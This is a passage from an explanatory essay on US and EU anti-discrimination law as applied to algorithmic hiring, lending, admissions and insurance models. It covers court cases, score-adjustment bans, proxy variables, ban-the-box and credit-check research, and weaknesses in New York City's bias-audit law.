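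The pass rates clearly failed the four-fifths rule, and Kennedy agreed that the city had to examine its tests closely. But a disparity is only the first step of a claim, so the city also needed strong evidence either that the exams were not job related or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with less impact. It had strong evidence of neither, and had not asked the consultants for the technical report that their contract provided for. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, would have required only good cause to believe that the exams could not survive a challenge.

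An AI developer can meet this test more easily than New Haven could. The city relied on brief remarks about other kinds of exam from a competitor of the consultant it had hired. A developer who has searched properly has an actual alternative and has measured its accuracy and disparity on fresh records. If the two models are equally accurate, those measurements provide much of the evidence New Haven lacked. The employer's defence is weaker if the fairer model is less accurate, because the employer then cannot be confident that a court would have required the switch.

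### Designing a test before anyone takes it

Kennedy distinguished discarding a test's results from designing the test. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals". New Haven's consultants had considered race at the design stage. They surveyed a disproportionately large number of minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates, and put two minority members on every three-person panel of oral examiners. The Court described these efforts with approval. A developer who collects extra training records from an underrepresented group is doing something similar.

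The distinction rests largely on what candidates had a right to expect. The New Haven firefighters had studied for months for a test whose rules the city had announced, whereas applicants screened by a model have rarely prepared for it and do not know its weights. But timing still matters. A developer who compares models on old records and picks one before scoring anybody is designing a test, but an employer that scores this month's applicants, dislikes the racial mix and rescores them with another model is doing roughly what New Haven did. If the employer changes the model only for future applicants, the change looks more like design because nobody loses a result already earned.

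Justice Scalia joined Kennedy's opinion but doubted that designing a hiring process to reduce a disparity was always lawful. He wrote that an employer that avoids an open quota but designs its hiring to reach the same result is still discriminating, "just one step up the chain".

### *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*

The Supreme Court has since become stricter about race in education. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered applicants' race in admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure and that their programmes relied on stereotypes and had no clear end date. He also wrote that, because places are limited, an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others. A college may still give applicants credit for courage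 or determination shown in an essay about how race affected their lives, but not for their race itself.

A college therefore cannot use race as an input to an admissions model or set a different cut-off for each racial group. The decision did not settle whether a college may choose race-blind criteria because it expects to admit more Black and Hispanic students with them. People who consider this unlawful often cite Roberts's statement that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". He was warning colleges not to use essays or other means to restore the system the Court had just struck down.

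The case also did not decide what private employers may do under Title VII, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Title VII uses much the same language as Title VI, which covered Harvard.

### *Coalition for TJ*

Two cases about public schools raise the question that the Harvard decision left open. The first concerns Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in northern Virginia, known as TJ, which relied heavily on standardised tests to admit students until the school board dropped them in 2020. Each middle school now gets places equal to 1.5 percent of its eighth-grade class, and the remaining applicants compete for about 100 more. Evaluators consider applicants' grades, an essay, a description of their skills, and factors such as family income and whether their middle school has sent few students to TJ. They do not see applicants' names or race.

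| Group | Share of offers, 2020 | Share of offers, 2021 | Share of applicants, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 73% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| White | 17.7% | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Black | Under 3% | 7.9% | 10.0% |

A group that included parents of applicants sued. A trial judge found that the board had acted partly to change the school's racial makeup, to the detriment of Asian Americans. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed, by two votes to one. The majority compared each group's share of offers with its share of applicants and found that Asian Americans had done better than any other group. It thought that comparing results under the new policy with results under the old one would turn past results into a permanent quota. It also found no evidence that the board had acted because the policy would harm Asian Americans.

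The Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, and Justice Alito (2024) dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. He compared Asian American applicants' chances before and after the admissions change and saw a clear harm. He imagined a school where 15 percent of students are Black but 10 of the 12 basketball players are. On the principal's orders, the coach invents a neutral reason to drop five Black players. Alito argued that nobody would have suffered discrimination under the Fourth Circuit's measure, because the team would still be 42 percent Black, a larger share than in the school.

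Alito's example shows a serious weakness in the applicant-pool comparison, but the before-and-after comparison has one too. In the worked example, dropping the postcode cuts group A's hires from 50 to about 25. Under a before-and-after comparison, this is a harm to group A, even though the original 50 resulted from the supervisors' bias against group B.

### The Montgomery County case

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider the applicant-pool comparison in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). The case concerns selective programmes at four middle schools in Maryland. The school system screens every student by grades, reading level, test scores and other information, such as whether the student gets free or reduced-price meals. Students who qualify enter a lottery.

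To qualify, a student must score at or above the 85th percentile on a standardised test, compared with students from schools with similar poverty levels. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the parents' lawyers, Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), say that students at the wealthiest schools needed a score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district to enter the science lottery, while those at the poorest needed the 60th. Asian American students are concentrated in the wealthier schools.

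A trial judge dismissed the challenge because Asian Americans won a larger share of places than of applications, and because the parents had alleged no facts that suggested a racial motive for the lottery. The district had introduced the lottery when the pandemic prevented an in-person exam. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2026. The parents had conceded that they could not meet the standard in *Coalition for TJ*, a binding precedent.

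The Supreme Court will decide whether plaintiffs must show an "aggregate disparate impact" on their racial group, measured against the group's share of applicants. The parents had asked the broader question of whether they had to show any disparate impact before a court could consider evidence of intent. Their brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the school board's is due on January 19, 2027.

Roper and colleagues argue that the Constitution protects individuals, not groups. Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, a government could set a racial target, reach it through a neutral proxy and avoid any inquiry into its motives. The appeals courts for New York and Philadelphia have rejected that rule, while the appeals court for Boston uses a similar rule. In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, Somin (2026) agrees with the parents and warns that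 the Fourth Circuit's rule would permit deliberate discrimination against Asians and other minorities. Somin is a law professor married to one of the lawyers in the TJ case.

The board's lawyers, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026), reply in *Brief in Opposition* that all these courts require some disparate impact, even if they measure it differently. They add that the parents' case would fail anyway because it does not plausibly allege discriminatory intent. A victory for the parents could revive their lawsuit, as ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) notes, but would not settle whether the lottery is discriminatory.

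### What the possible answers mean for choosing a model

Suppose a state student-loan agency has been using Model 1 from the earlier lending example, which approves 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. To narrow the racial gap, it switches to the equally accurate Model 2, which approves 52 from group A and 48 from group B. As a result, five fewer sound borrowers in group A get loans, and five more in group B do.

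If the Court requires the applicant-pool comparison, a rejected applicant from group A will lose, because group A makes up 50 percent of the applicants and still gets 52 percent of the loans. A judge would never consider the agency's motive. Public bodies could then choose models for their racial effects with fairly little legal risk, as long as they did not push any group's share of approvals below its share of applicants.

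If the Court rejects that comparison but still requires some harm, the applicant could point to the drop in approvals from 60 to 52, or perhaps to a loan that Model 1 would have granted. The case would then depend on motive, and the agency's search records would be important evidence because they would show that it compared models by race. The Court would still have to decide, in this case or a later one, whether wanting to narrow a gap is a discriminatory purpose.

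The Court could go further and allow a claim based on motive without proof of harm to the group. An agency might then have to defend a search that barely changed who got loans. The question the justices accepted does not require them to go that far.

These answers would directly bind only public bodies. Under Title VII, a person who loses a job because of race can already sue, however well their racial group does overall. But Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could affect disparate-impact law in employment too. The Office of Legal Counsel already cites Alito's dissent in its opinion on Title VII.

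### Whether a racial motive taints a neutral rule

The Office makes the broadest objection to such searches. It considers even a neutral action intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, because the action harms the members of the group who are "balanced down". On this view, choosing Model 2 is intentional discrimination even though the model does not use anyone's race as an input, since the agency chose it because of race and some people lost loans as a result.

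Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, rejects this view in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that considering race while building a model is not automatically disparate treatment, and so does not always need the special justification that courts demand for affirmative action. A developer makes many choices that change who gets selected, and no version of the model is the default, so an applicant who would have done better under another version has not lost anything they were entitled to.

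Jason Bent, a law professor at Stetson University, relies less on this argument. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), he concludes that the law leaves room for race-aware design even if courts treat it as affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed employers to consider race or sex to correct a marked imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group, within limits that protected other workers. Those decisions still stand, but Bent wrote before the Harvard decision, and today's Court may not extend them to algorithms.

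Kim's argument is convincing for a new model. If small changes in training produce thousands of equally accurate versions, nearly every rejected applicant could find one that would have accepted them. The argument is weaker when a firm replaces a model already in use, because applicants can then point to a real policy that treated them better. It also doesn't fully answer Alito's basketball example, since the players have no right to a particular selection rule either.

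A better reply to Alito is that the coach in his example expects the change to hurt the team and makes it only to reach a racial balance. A developer who picks the fairer of two equally accurate models removes a disparity that served no purpose. The developer's position would be even stronger if it promised in advance to make the same choice whichever group was behind. But a developer who gives up three points of accuracy to reach a target is much more like the coach.

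### Using the trait in training

A developer can also use race or sex to train a model but not to score applicants. One method is the penalty for disparity described earlier, which makes the model give less weight to inputs that separate the groups. The objection is that race has still influenced the weights, so an applicant whose strengths lie in those inputs may lose a job for a racial reason.

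In 2011 the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed another method, which uses the trait in training to keep other variables from acting as proxies for it. Suppose that in the worked example postcode is a less perfect guide to group, with 90 percent of applicants in one postcode from group A and 90 percent in the other from group B. A model trained without group would score capable applicants 0.97 in the first postcode and 0.73 in the second. If the developer includes group in training, the model attributes the difference in ratings to group and gives postcode no weight. The developer then uses the same average value for group when scoring every applicant, so every capable applicant gets 0.85.

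This method uses race data to reduce the influence of race on the score, so it should be easier to defend than other uses of race in training. A rule against any use of race would prohibit the method and leave the proxy in place. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that American law has no such rule. She thinks the law sometimes allows an algorithm to use race to determine which other information is relevant, particularly if that makes its predictions more accurate.

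### Whether the 1991 ban reaches training

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of, use different cut-offs for, or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests because of race, sex or the other traits in Title VII. This ban ended within-group scoring of the General Aptitude Test Battery. It covers hiring and promotion, but not credit or admissions, and does not mention age or disability. The Act does not define a test, but a model that scores job applicants works much like one, so an employer would be unwise to assume that the ban does not apply.

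The stronger argument for developers is that training happens before any results exist. An employer cannot alter a score that the model has not yet produced, and choosing a model's weights resembles choosing the questions for an exam. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

*Ricci* gives some support to considering race to reduce a disparity, but also shows the limits. New Haven argued that it could have counted the oral exam for 70 percent of the score, or used banding, which treats scores that round to the same whole number as ties. Either method would have applied to every firefighter alike and made some Black candidates eligible for promotion. The Court replied that changing the weights could well have violated Title VII's ban on adjusting test results by race, and that adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have violated it. An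 employer that retrains a model and rescores the same applicants to improve the racial mix therefore takes a serious legal risk, even if the new model doesn't use race as an input.

### Correcting labels by group

When supervisors have rated one group too low, a developer can correct that group's ratings before training a model on them. The argument for this is that it repairs a mistake and gives nobody a preference. The ratings are also of past workers, so changing them does not directly alter any applicant's test result.

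Correcting labels before training can have the same effect as adding 0.3 to the scores of capable applicants from group B, which is the kind of adjustment the ban forbids. If the model can tell who belongs to group B, training on corrected labels gives those applicants the same score of 1.0. A judge who cares about substance may see no difference between the two methods. Strong evidence that the supervisors erred might not help the developer, because *Ricci* did not say that a strong basis in evidence excuses a violation of the ban on adjusting scores.

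An employer can avoid most of this risk by having every worker's output re-rated by people who don't know whose it is. This corrects individual ratings regardless of the worker's group, and the employer needs race data only to check the effect. It is slower and more expensive than dividing a whole group's scores by 0.7, and it works only if the employer has kept samples of the work.

### Separate cut-offs

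Separate cut-offs use race or sex most directly, because two people with the same score can get different decisions. Defenders argue that the same score may indicate different ability in different groups. In the worked example, a score of 0.7 in group B indicates the same ability as 1.0 in group A, so requiring 1.0 from everyone holds group B to a higher standard. Opponents reply that the law protects each applicant from decisions based on race or sex, even when a group average supports the decision.

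The 1991 ban largely rules out considering race or sex to reduce a disparity in employment test results. Courts have been more flexible about physical fitness tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit let the FBI require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees if the two numbers reflected the same level of fitness. But the court's reasoning depended on physical differences between the sexes, so it does not support different cut-offs by race.

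### Special purpose credit programmes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes an express exception for special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to economically disadvantaged people or meet other special social needs. Regulators had encouraged lenders to target these programmes, and some lenders used race or sex to decide who was eligible.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule no longer allows special purpose credit programmes to use race, colour, national origin or sex as eligibility criteria, and it sets conditions on using religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance. The Bureau reasoned that a programme open only to one group discriminates against everyone else. The opposing argument is that Congress created the exception for these programmes because equal rules had not given some groups equal access to credit,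 and that the rule defeats much of that purpose.

Steptoe advises lenders to consider replacing these criteria with neutral ones, such as income or location. A programme for low-income borrowers in certain districts can reach many of the same people. But if the lender chose the districts for their racial makeup, it could face the same objection that the Virginia school board faced.

### The European Union's rule on sensitive data

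European law has separate rules on using sensitive data to find bias. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other traits, with limited exceptions, but sex is not one of the listed traits. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, consumer credit and admissions. They may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

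This gives European developers clearer permission than American law does to measure a disparity, though under tighter conditions. It does not authorise every method of correcting it. In *Kalanke v. Bremen* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in grades where women were underrepresented. A developer who set a lower cut-off for women would probably face the same objection.

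The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit. The European Commission's original proposal would also let developers of AI systems that are not high-risk, and organisations that use AI systems, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

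## Whether rules that restrict prediction achieve their aims

A lawful remedy may still do little for the people it is meant to help. Legislatures and courts have hidden information from decision-makers, banned an accurate predictor, replaced a selection rule and required firms to publish audits. Researchers have measured the effects of some of the older rules, but most of the evidence concerns human managers and simple formulas.

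### Hiding criminal records from employers

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, though employers can usually check later. Twenty-four states had adopted such policies by the time the first studies appeared, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* Supporters expected the laws to help Black men, who are more likely than others to have records.

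An employer who cannot see whether an applicant has a criminal record may guess from the applicant's group. Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B have records, and the employer refuses to interview anyone whose chance of having one is above 20 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed when the employer sees records | 90 | 70 |
| Chance of a record when the employer can't see it | 10% | 30% |
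| Interviewed when the employer guesses | 100 | 0 |

Hiding the records helps the 10 people in group A with records but excludes 70 people in group B without them. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It is illegal in hiring if the groups differ by race or sex, but a rejected applicant can rarely prove it.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested whether laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications increase racial discrimination. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect in 2015, and randomly varied the applicants' race and criminal history. Employers that asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back an applicant without one. At companies that had to remove the question,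 white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more afterwards. Agan and Starr think employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race.

Callbacks don't always lead to jobs, so Doleac and Hansen studied employment in *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?* Cities, counties and states adopted ban-the-box laws at different times, which let them compare people covered by a new law with similar people elsewhere. They found that employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among young Black men without a college degree and by 2.3 points among young Hispanic men without one. According to Econofact's *The Effects of ‘Ban the Box’ on the Employment of Black Men*, the effect on Black men grew over time.

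Studies disagree about how ban-the-box laws affect employment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study: ‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, Shoag and Veuger concluded that the laws help low-skilled Black workers and probably harm women, who are less likely to have convictions. Burton and Wasser later corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. They still found a fall in Black men's employment in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had used, but no clear effect in a much larger census survey. Evan Rose found that Seattle's 2013 law made almost no difference to the employment or earnings of people with criminal records, perhaps because employers ran their background checks later.

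The callback experiment is the strongest of these results because the applicants differed only in ways the researchers had chosen. It shows that some employers replaced a fact about the applicant with a guess based on race. It is still uncertain how many jobs applicants lost as a result. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for the laws, blamed employers' racial profiling rather than the policy. This fairly describes who did wrong, but a legislature still has to consider how employers will respond.

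### Banning credit checks

Several states have restricted employers' use of credit reports, partly because Black applicants have lower average credit scores. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that these bans reduced Black job seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper also estimated that the involuntary separation rate among newly hired Black workers rose by 4 points, which suggests that employers also became worse at choosing whom to hire.

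Their explanation is that removing a signal can hurt a group even if the group scores worse on it, depending on how precise the signal is compared with the employer's other information. They think employers learn less from interviews about Black applicants than about others, so a credit report can correct a poor impression of a good Black applicant.

For example, suppose that quality averages 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer hires anyone it estimates at 62 or more. Interview impressions have a typical error of 5 points for group A and 10 for group B. Credit reports have a typical error of 7 points for both. One applicant from each group makes an impression worth 70 on every measure the employer uses. A careful employer gives less weight to noisier evidence and reaches these estimates:

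| Evidence | Applicant from group A | Applicant from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and credit report | 67 | 65 |
| Interview only | 66 | 60 |

The ban barely affects the first applicant and costs the second the job.

*No More Credit Score* (Shoag 2016) found that after bans on employer credit checks, employment rose in the areas with the lowest credit scores, so the bans helped some of the people they targeted. But employers began to ask for more education and experience in place of credit checks, and Black workers did relatively worse overall. A Cato Institute brief on the same research, which drew on 74 million job postings, reports that the gains in areas with average scores below 620 came with relative losses in areas between 630 and 650. A degree requirement is similar to the diploma rule that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*, so the bans may have replaced one source of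 disparate impact with another.

*Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, estimates that job vacancies in the average county fell by about 12 percent relative to trend after a state banned the checks. Vacancies in exempt occupations did not fall, which makes a general downturn a less likely cause.

### Sex and the price of insurance

European law went further and banned insurers from basing prices on sex, a predictor whose accuracy was not in dispute. Young men have more car accidents than young women, and women live longer than men, so insurers charged them different prices. A 2004 EU directive prohibited this practice but let member states keep price differences based on relevant and accurate statistics. A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged that exception.

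In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception, effective December 21, 2012. It reasoned that the directive treated men and women as in comparable situations when they bought insurance, so an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's purpose, whether or not the insurers' figures were accurate.

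The EU ban on pricing insurance by sex still allows insurers to use sex in other ways. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that insurers may record customers' sex, use it to calculate their reserves, and advertise to one sex. They may also consider sex when interpreting medical information, since a family history of breast cancer means something different for a man than for a woman. Insurers may still charge by age, but two customers who differ only in sex must pay the same for a new policy.

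The gap between men's and women's car insurance prices in Britain narrowed at first. Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013) found that average premiums had risen 8 percent for women and fallen 6 percent for men, which cut the gap from 14 to 2 percent. Women aged 17 and 18 paid 50 percent more. But the BBC's *Motor insurance cost 'widens between sexes'* cites another comparison site, where men's quotes for the cheapest deals were 20 percent higher than women's in that same month and 27 percent higher in 2017. Insurers attribute the difference to the cars men drive, their mileage and their claims.

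The evidence on overall prices conflicts too. Newcastle University (2016) cites an analysis of 7 million British quotes in which premiums fell by £146 over the first year and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* cites a German newspaper headline from January 2013 that described the new tariffs as "more expensive for all". None of these comparisons separates the ban's effect on insurance prices from other influences, and the British sites cover different customers.

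### How much of the banned predictor came back

Premiums can differ by sex under the ban for two reasons. Men may drive more powerful cars, which cost more to insure whoever drives them, or insurers may charge extra for a powerful car partly because its driver is probably a man. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, separated these two effects using about 36,000 German policies from 2011.

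The researchers first estimated prices with sex included, and men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 more a year than comparable women. They then removed sex and re-estimated the formula, so the other inputs could act as proxies for it. For comparison, they used Pope and Sydnor's method, which includes the trait in training and then averages it out.

The two versions gave almost identical prices for drivers aged about 26 to 65, so proxies had little effect in that range. Their effect was larger for the youngest and oldest drivers, and largest for young women, who kept part of their old discount through inputs such as engine power. Letting the effect of each input vary with age made the proxies stronger. Removing sex from the formula reduced its fit to the insurer's prices by less than 1 percent.

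Most customers were middle-aged, and men and women of that age already paid about the same, so that small loss does not show that sex was a poor predictor for young drivers. Aseervatham and colleagues modelled prices from before the ban, so their results show what an insurer could have done rather than what insurers did.

### The European test of proportionality

*Test-Achats* concerned direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment. The use of engine power falls under indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule if its aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. European law applies the same test to race, and to hiring as well as insurance.

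The Commission's examples show that an input is not permitted merely because it predicts risk. An insurer may charge more for a larger engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. But it may not base car premiums on the driver's height or weight, which would mostly stand in for sex.

A practice can also be unlawful even when no equally good alternative exists. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had tried to stop tampering by mounting its meters six or seven metres high in a mainly Roma district, while meters elsewhere were below two metres. The Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to ask whether a less harmful method would work and, even if none would, whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim. Title VII's third step, by contrast, depends on finding an alternative.

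In the worked example, the postcode would probably fail the European test. The employer's legitimate aim is to hire capable people, and the postcode doesn't help identify them once the employer has the skills test. An employer who defined the aim as high ratings would have a better argument, so a European court would also have to decide how well the outcome label, here the ratings, measures capability. In the case of inherited disadvantage, the skills test would probably pass because the job requires the skill, though a judge could still weigh how much harm the test did.

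The European test lets a judge consider the size of the loss on each side, which the American steps allow only indirectly. But it leaves developers uncertain, because even after measuring accuracy and disparity they can't calculate in advance what a court will call disproportionate.

### The Texas top ten percent plan

Texas replaced its selection rule after a federal appeals court stopped its public universities from considering race. A 1997 state law guaranteed a place at any of them to students in the top tenth of their high-school class. If a university has 20 places for two schools of 100 students each, ranking everyone by test score might give 18 places to the richer school and two to the poorer one, while the law gives each school ten. The law raises minority admissions only to the extent that minority students are concentrated in the schools that gain places.

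Black, Denning and Rothstein (2023), in *Winners and Losers?*, used state records to follow two sets of students. Highly ranked students at disadvantaged schools gained access to selective universities. Lower-ranked students at advantaged schools tended to lose it. They compared how each set fared before and after the law:

| | Gained access | Lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment in any college | Rose | No decline |
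| Selectivity of college | Rose | Fell |
| Graduation | Rose | No decline |
| Earnings | Some evidence of gains after 7–9 years | No decline |

Black, Denning and Rothstein conclude that a rule Texas introduced to improve equity also seems to have improved efficiency. Students from advantaged schools who lost places did about as well elsewhere, so the places were worth more to the students who gained them. This bears on what a college should predict, because a model that ranks applicants by expected grades does not measure that difference and might favour the students from advantaged schools.

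The plan made less difference to students near the cut-off. In *Top 10 Percent Plan Shifts Students to Public Colleges, Study Finds* (2014), published in the University of Texas alumni magazine, The Alcalde, a researcher says that students who just missed automatic admission were as likely to enrol in a selective college as those who just qualified. The Manhattan Institute's *Why Percent Plans for University Admissions Are Not a Colorblind Success*, which is critical of such plans, reports that students admitted to the main campus in Austin under the plan began with higher grades than other students, and that the two groups' grades converged after a few years.

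*Jockeying for Position*, by Cullen, Long and Reback, examined which schools students moved to between eighth and tenth grade, before and after the law. Some families responded to the law by choosing a school with lower-achieving classmates to improve their child's rank. These students typically displaced minority students from the top tenth, but the effect on its racial makeup was small.

The plan therefore widened access to selective universities, and there is little sign that it harmed the students it displaced. It is more doubtful as a substitute for considering race, because it depends on segregated schools and minority students can also lose places to newcomers. Legislators adopted the plan partly for its racial effect, so a broad ruling against the Montgomery County lottery could put it at risk. An employer could not easily copy the plan, because a firm wants the workers who will do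 the job best and is not normally concerned with how much each applicant would gain from being hired.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates, but the law does not restrict prediction itself.

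*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and racial group if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scores above the median if it gives scores. The auditor then reports each group's impact ratio, the figure used in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

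An impact ratio based on the share of each group scoring above the median can equal 1, indicating no disparity, even when an employer hires only men. Suppose groups A and B in the worked example are men and women. The model gives the 50 capable men a score of 1.0, the 50 capable women 0.7 and the other 100 people 0. The median is 0.35, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1. The employer could publish that ratio and still fill all 50 jobs with men by hiring the top scorers.

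Local Law 144 does not require the auditor to check validity, meaning whether a tool's scores predict job performance. With enough applicants, a tool that scored them at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. One auditor used randomly generated scores as test data in place of real ones. An audit under the law therefore gives an employer no evidence that its tool is job-related, which the employer must show at the second step of a disparate-impact case.

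Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Just over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Some employers relied on data pooled from several companies, so readers often could not tell whether an audit included any of the employer's own applicants.

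In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If they were all women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that the true ratio could be below 0.8 in 70 percent of cases. Under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, that share fell to 28 percent.

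### Who complied and who checked

An earlier search by Wright and colleagues found posted audits from 18 of 391 employers. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer broke the law, decided it was exempt or used no such tool, which Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". In the audits they found, 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8. That is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

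In December 2025 the state comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's helpline misrouted 75 percent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the city received two complaints in two years. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

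The small number of complaints is unsurprising, since applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out the bias audits that the law requires, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more bias audits, but they would still not assess validity and could miss a disparity in scores above the median.

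### When a model can reconstruct what a rule removed

Criminal records and credit reports contain information about individuals. When a law hid them, employers could still see or guess each applicant's race, and they gave it more weight. Sex in insurance and the postcode in the worked example mainly provide information about a group. Removing them does less harm if good information about individuals remains, such as a driver's claims history or a skills test result. A legislature that wants to hide information about individuals should therefore first ask what employers will use instead.

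Whether a rule succeeds also depends on its aim. *Test-Achats* stopped insurers from openly charging otherwise identical men and women different prices. It did not make men and women pay the same on average, though the Court had not required that. The Texas plan controlled the admission decision itself, so universities could not restore the old ranking through another input. Families could still respond by moving to another school, but that is much harder than adding a variable to a formula.

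AI developers can easily add variables, and many weak proxies together can predict a protected trait as well as one strong proxy. If nine inputs each have a correlation of only 0.2 with a person's sex, and none with one another, a linear model can combine them into a score whose correlation with sex is 0.6. In a simulation by Aseervatham and colleagues, one permitted input with a correlation of 0.6 restored about 30 percent of the price gap between men and women that deleting sex should have removed. A hiring model with hundreds of inputs could restore a larger share of a gap between the sexes. A ban on one named proxy, like Illinois's on zip codes, still lets developers use the others.

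Similarly, a model without access to criminal records may learn to penalise employment gaps and certain addresses. It might exaggerate the difference between groups less than the employers in Agan and Starr's experiment did, since it would estimate that difference from data. But it would apply the estimate to every applicant at every company that used the software.

Pope and Sydnor's method can limit this. Tsanakas, Lindholm and colleagues propose a version for insurers, according to Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing*. Neither would correct errors in the outcome label that are unrelated to the protected trait.

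A regulator can check whether a ban has worked by training a second model to predict the forbidden trait from the permitted inputs. If the second model succeeds, the inputs still contain information about the trait, though the firm's model may not be using it. The regulator then has to compare selection rates at the cut-off the firm uses, and ask for evidence that the score predicts job performance. In the worked example, comparing selection rates at that cut-off would change the published ratio from 1 to 0, and asking for evidence would lead the regulator to the supervisors' ratings.
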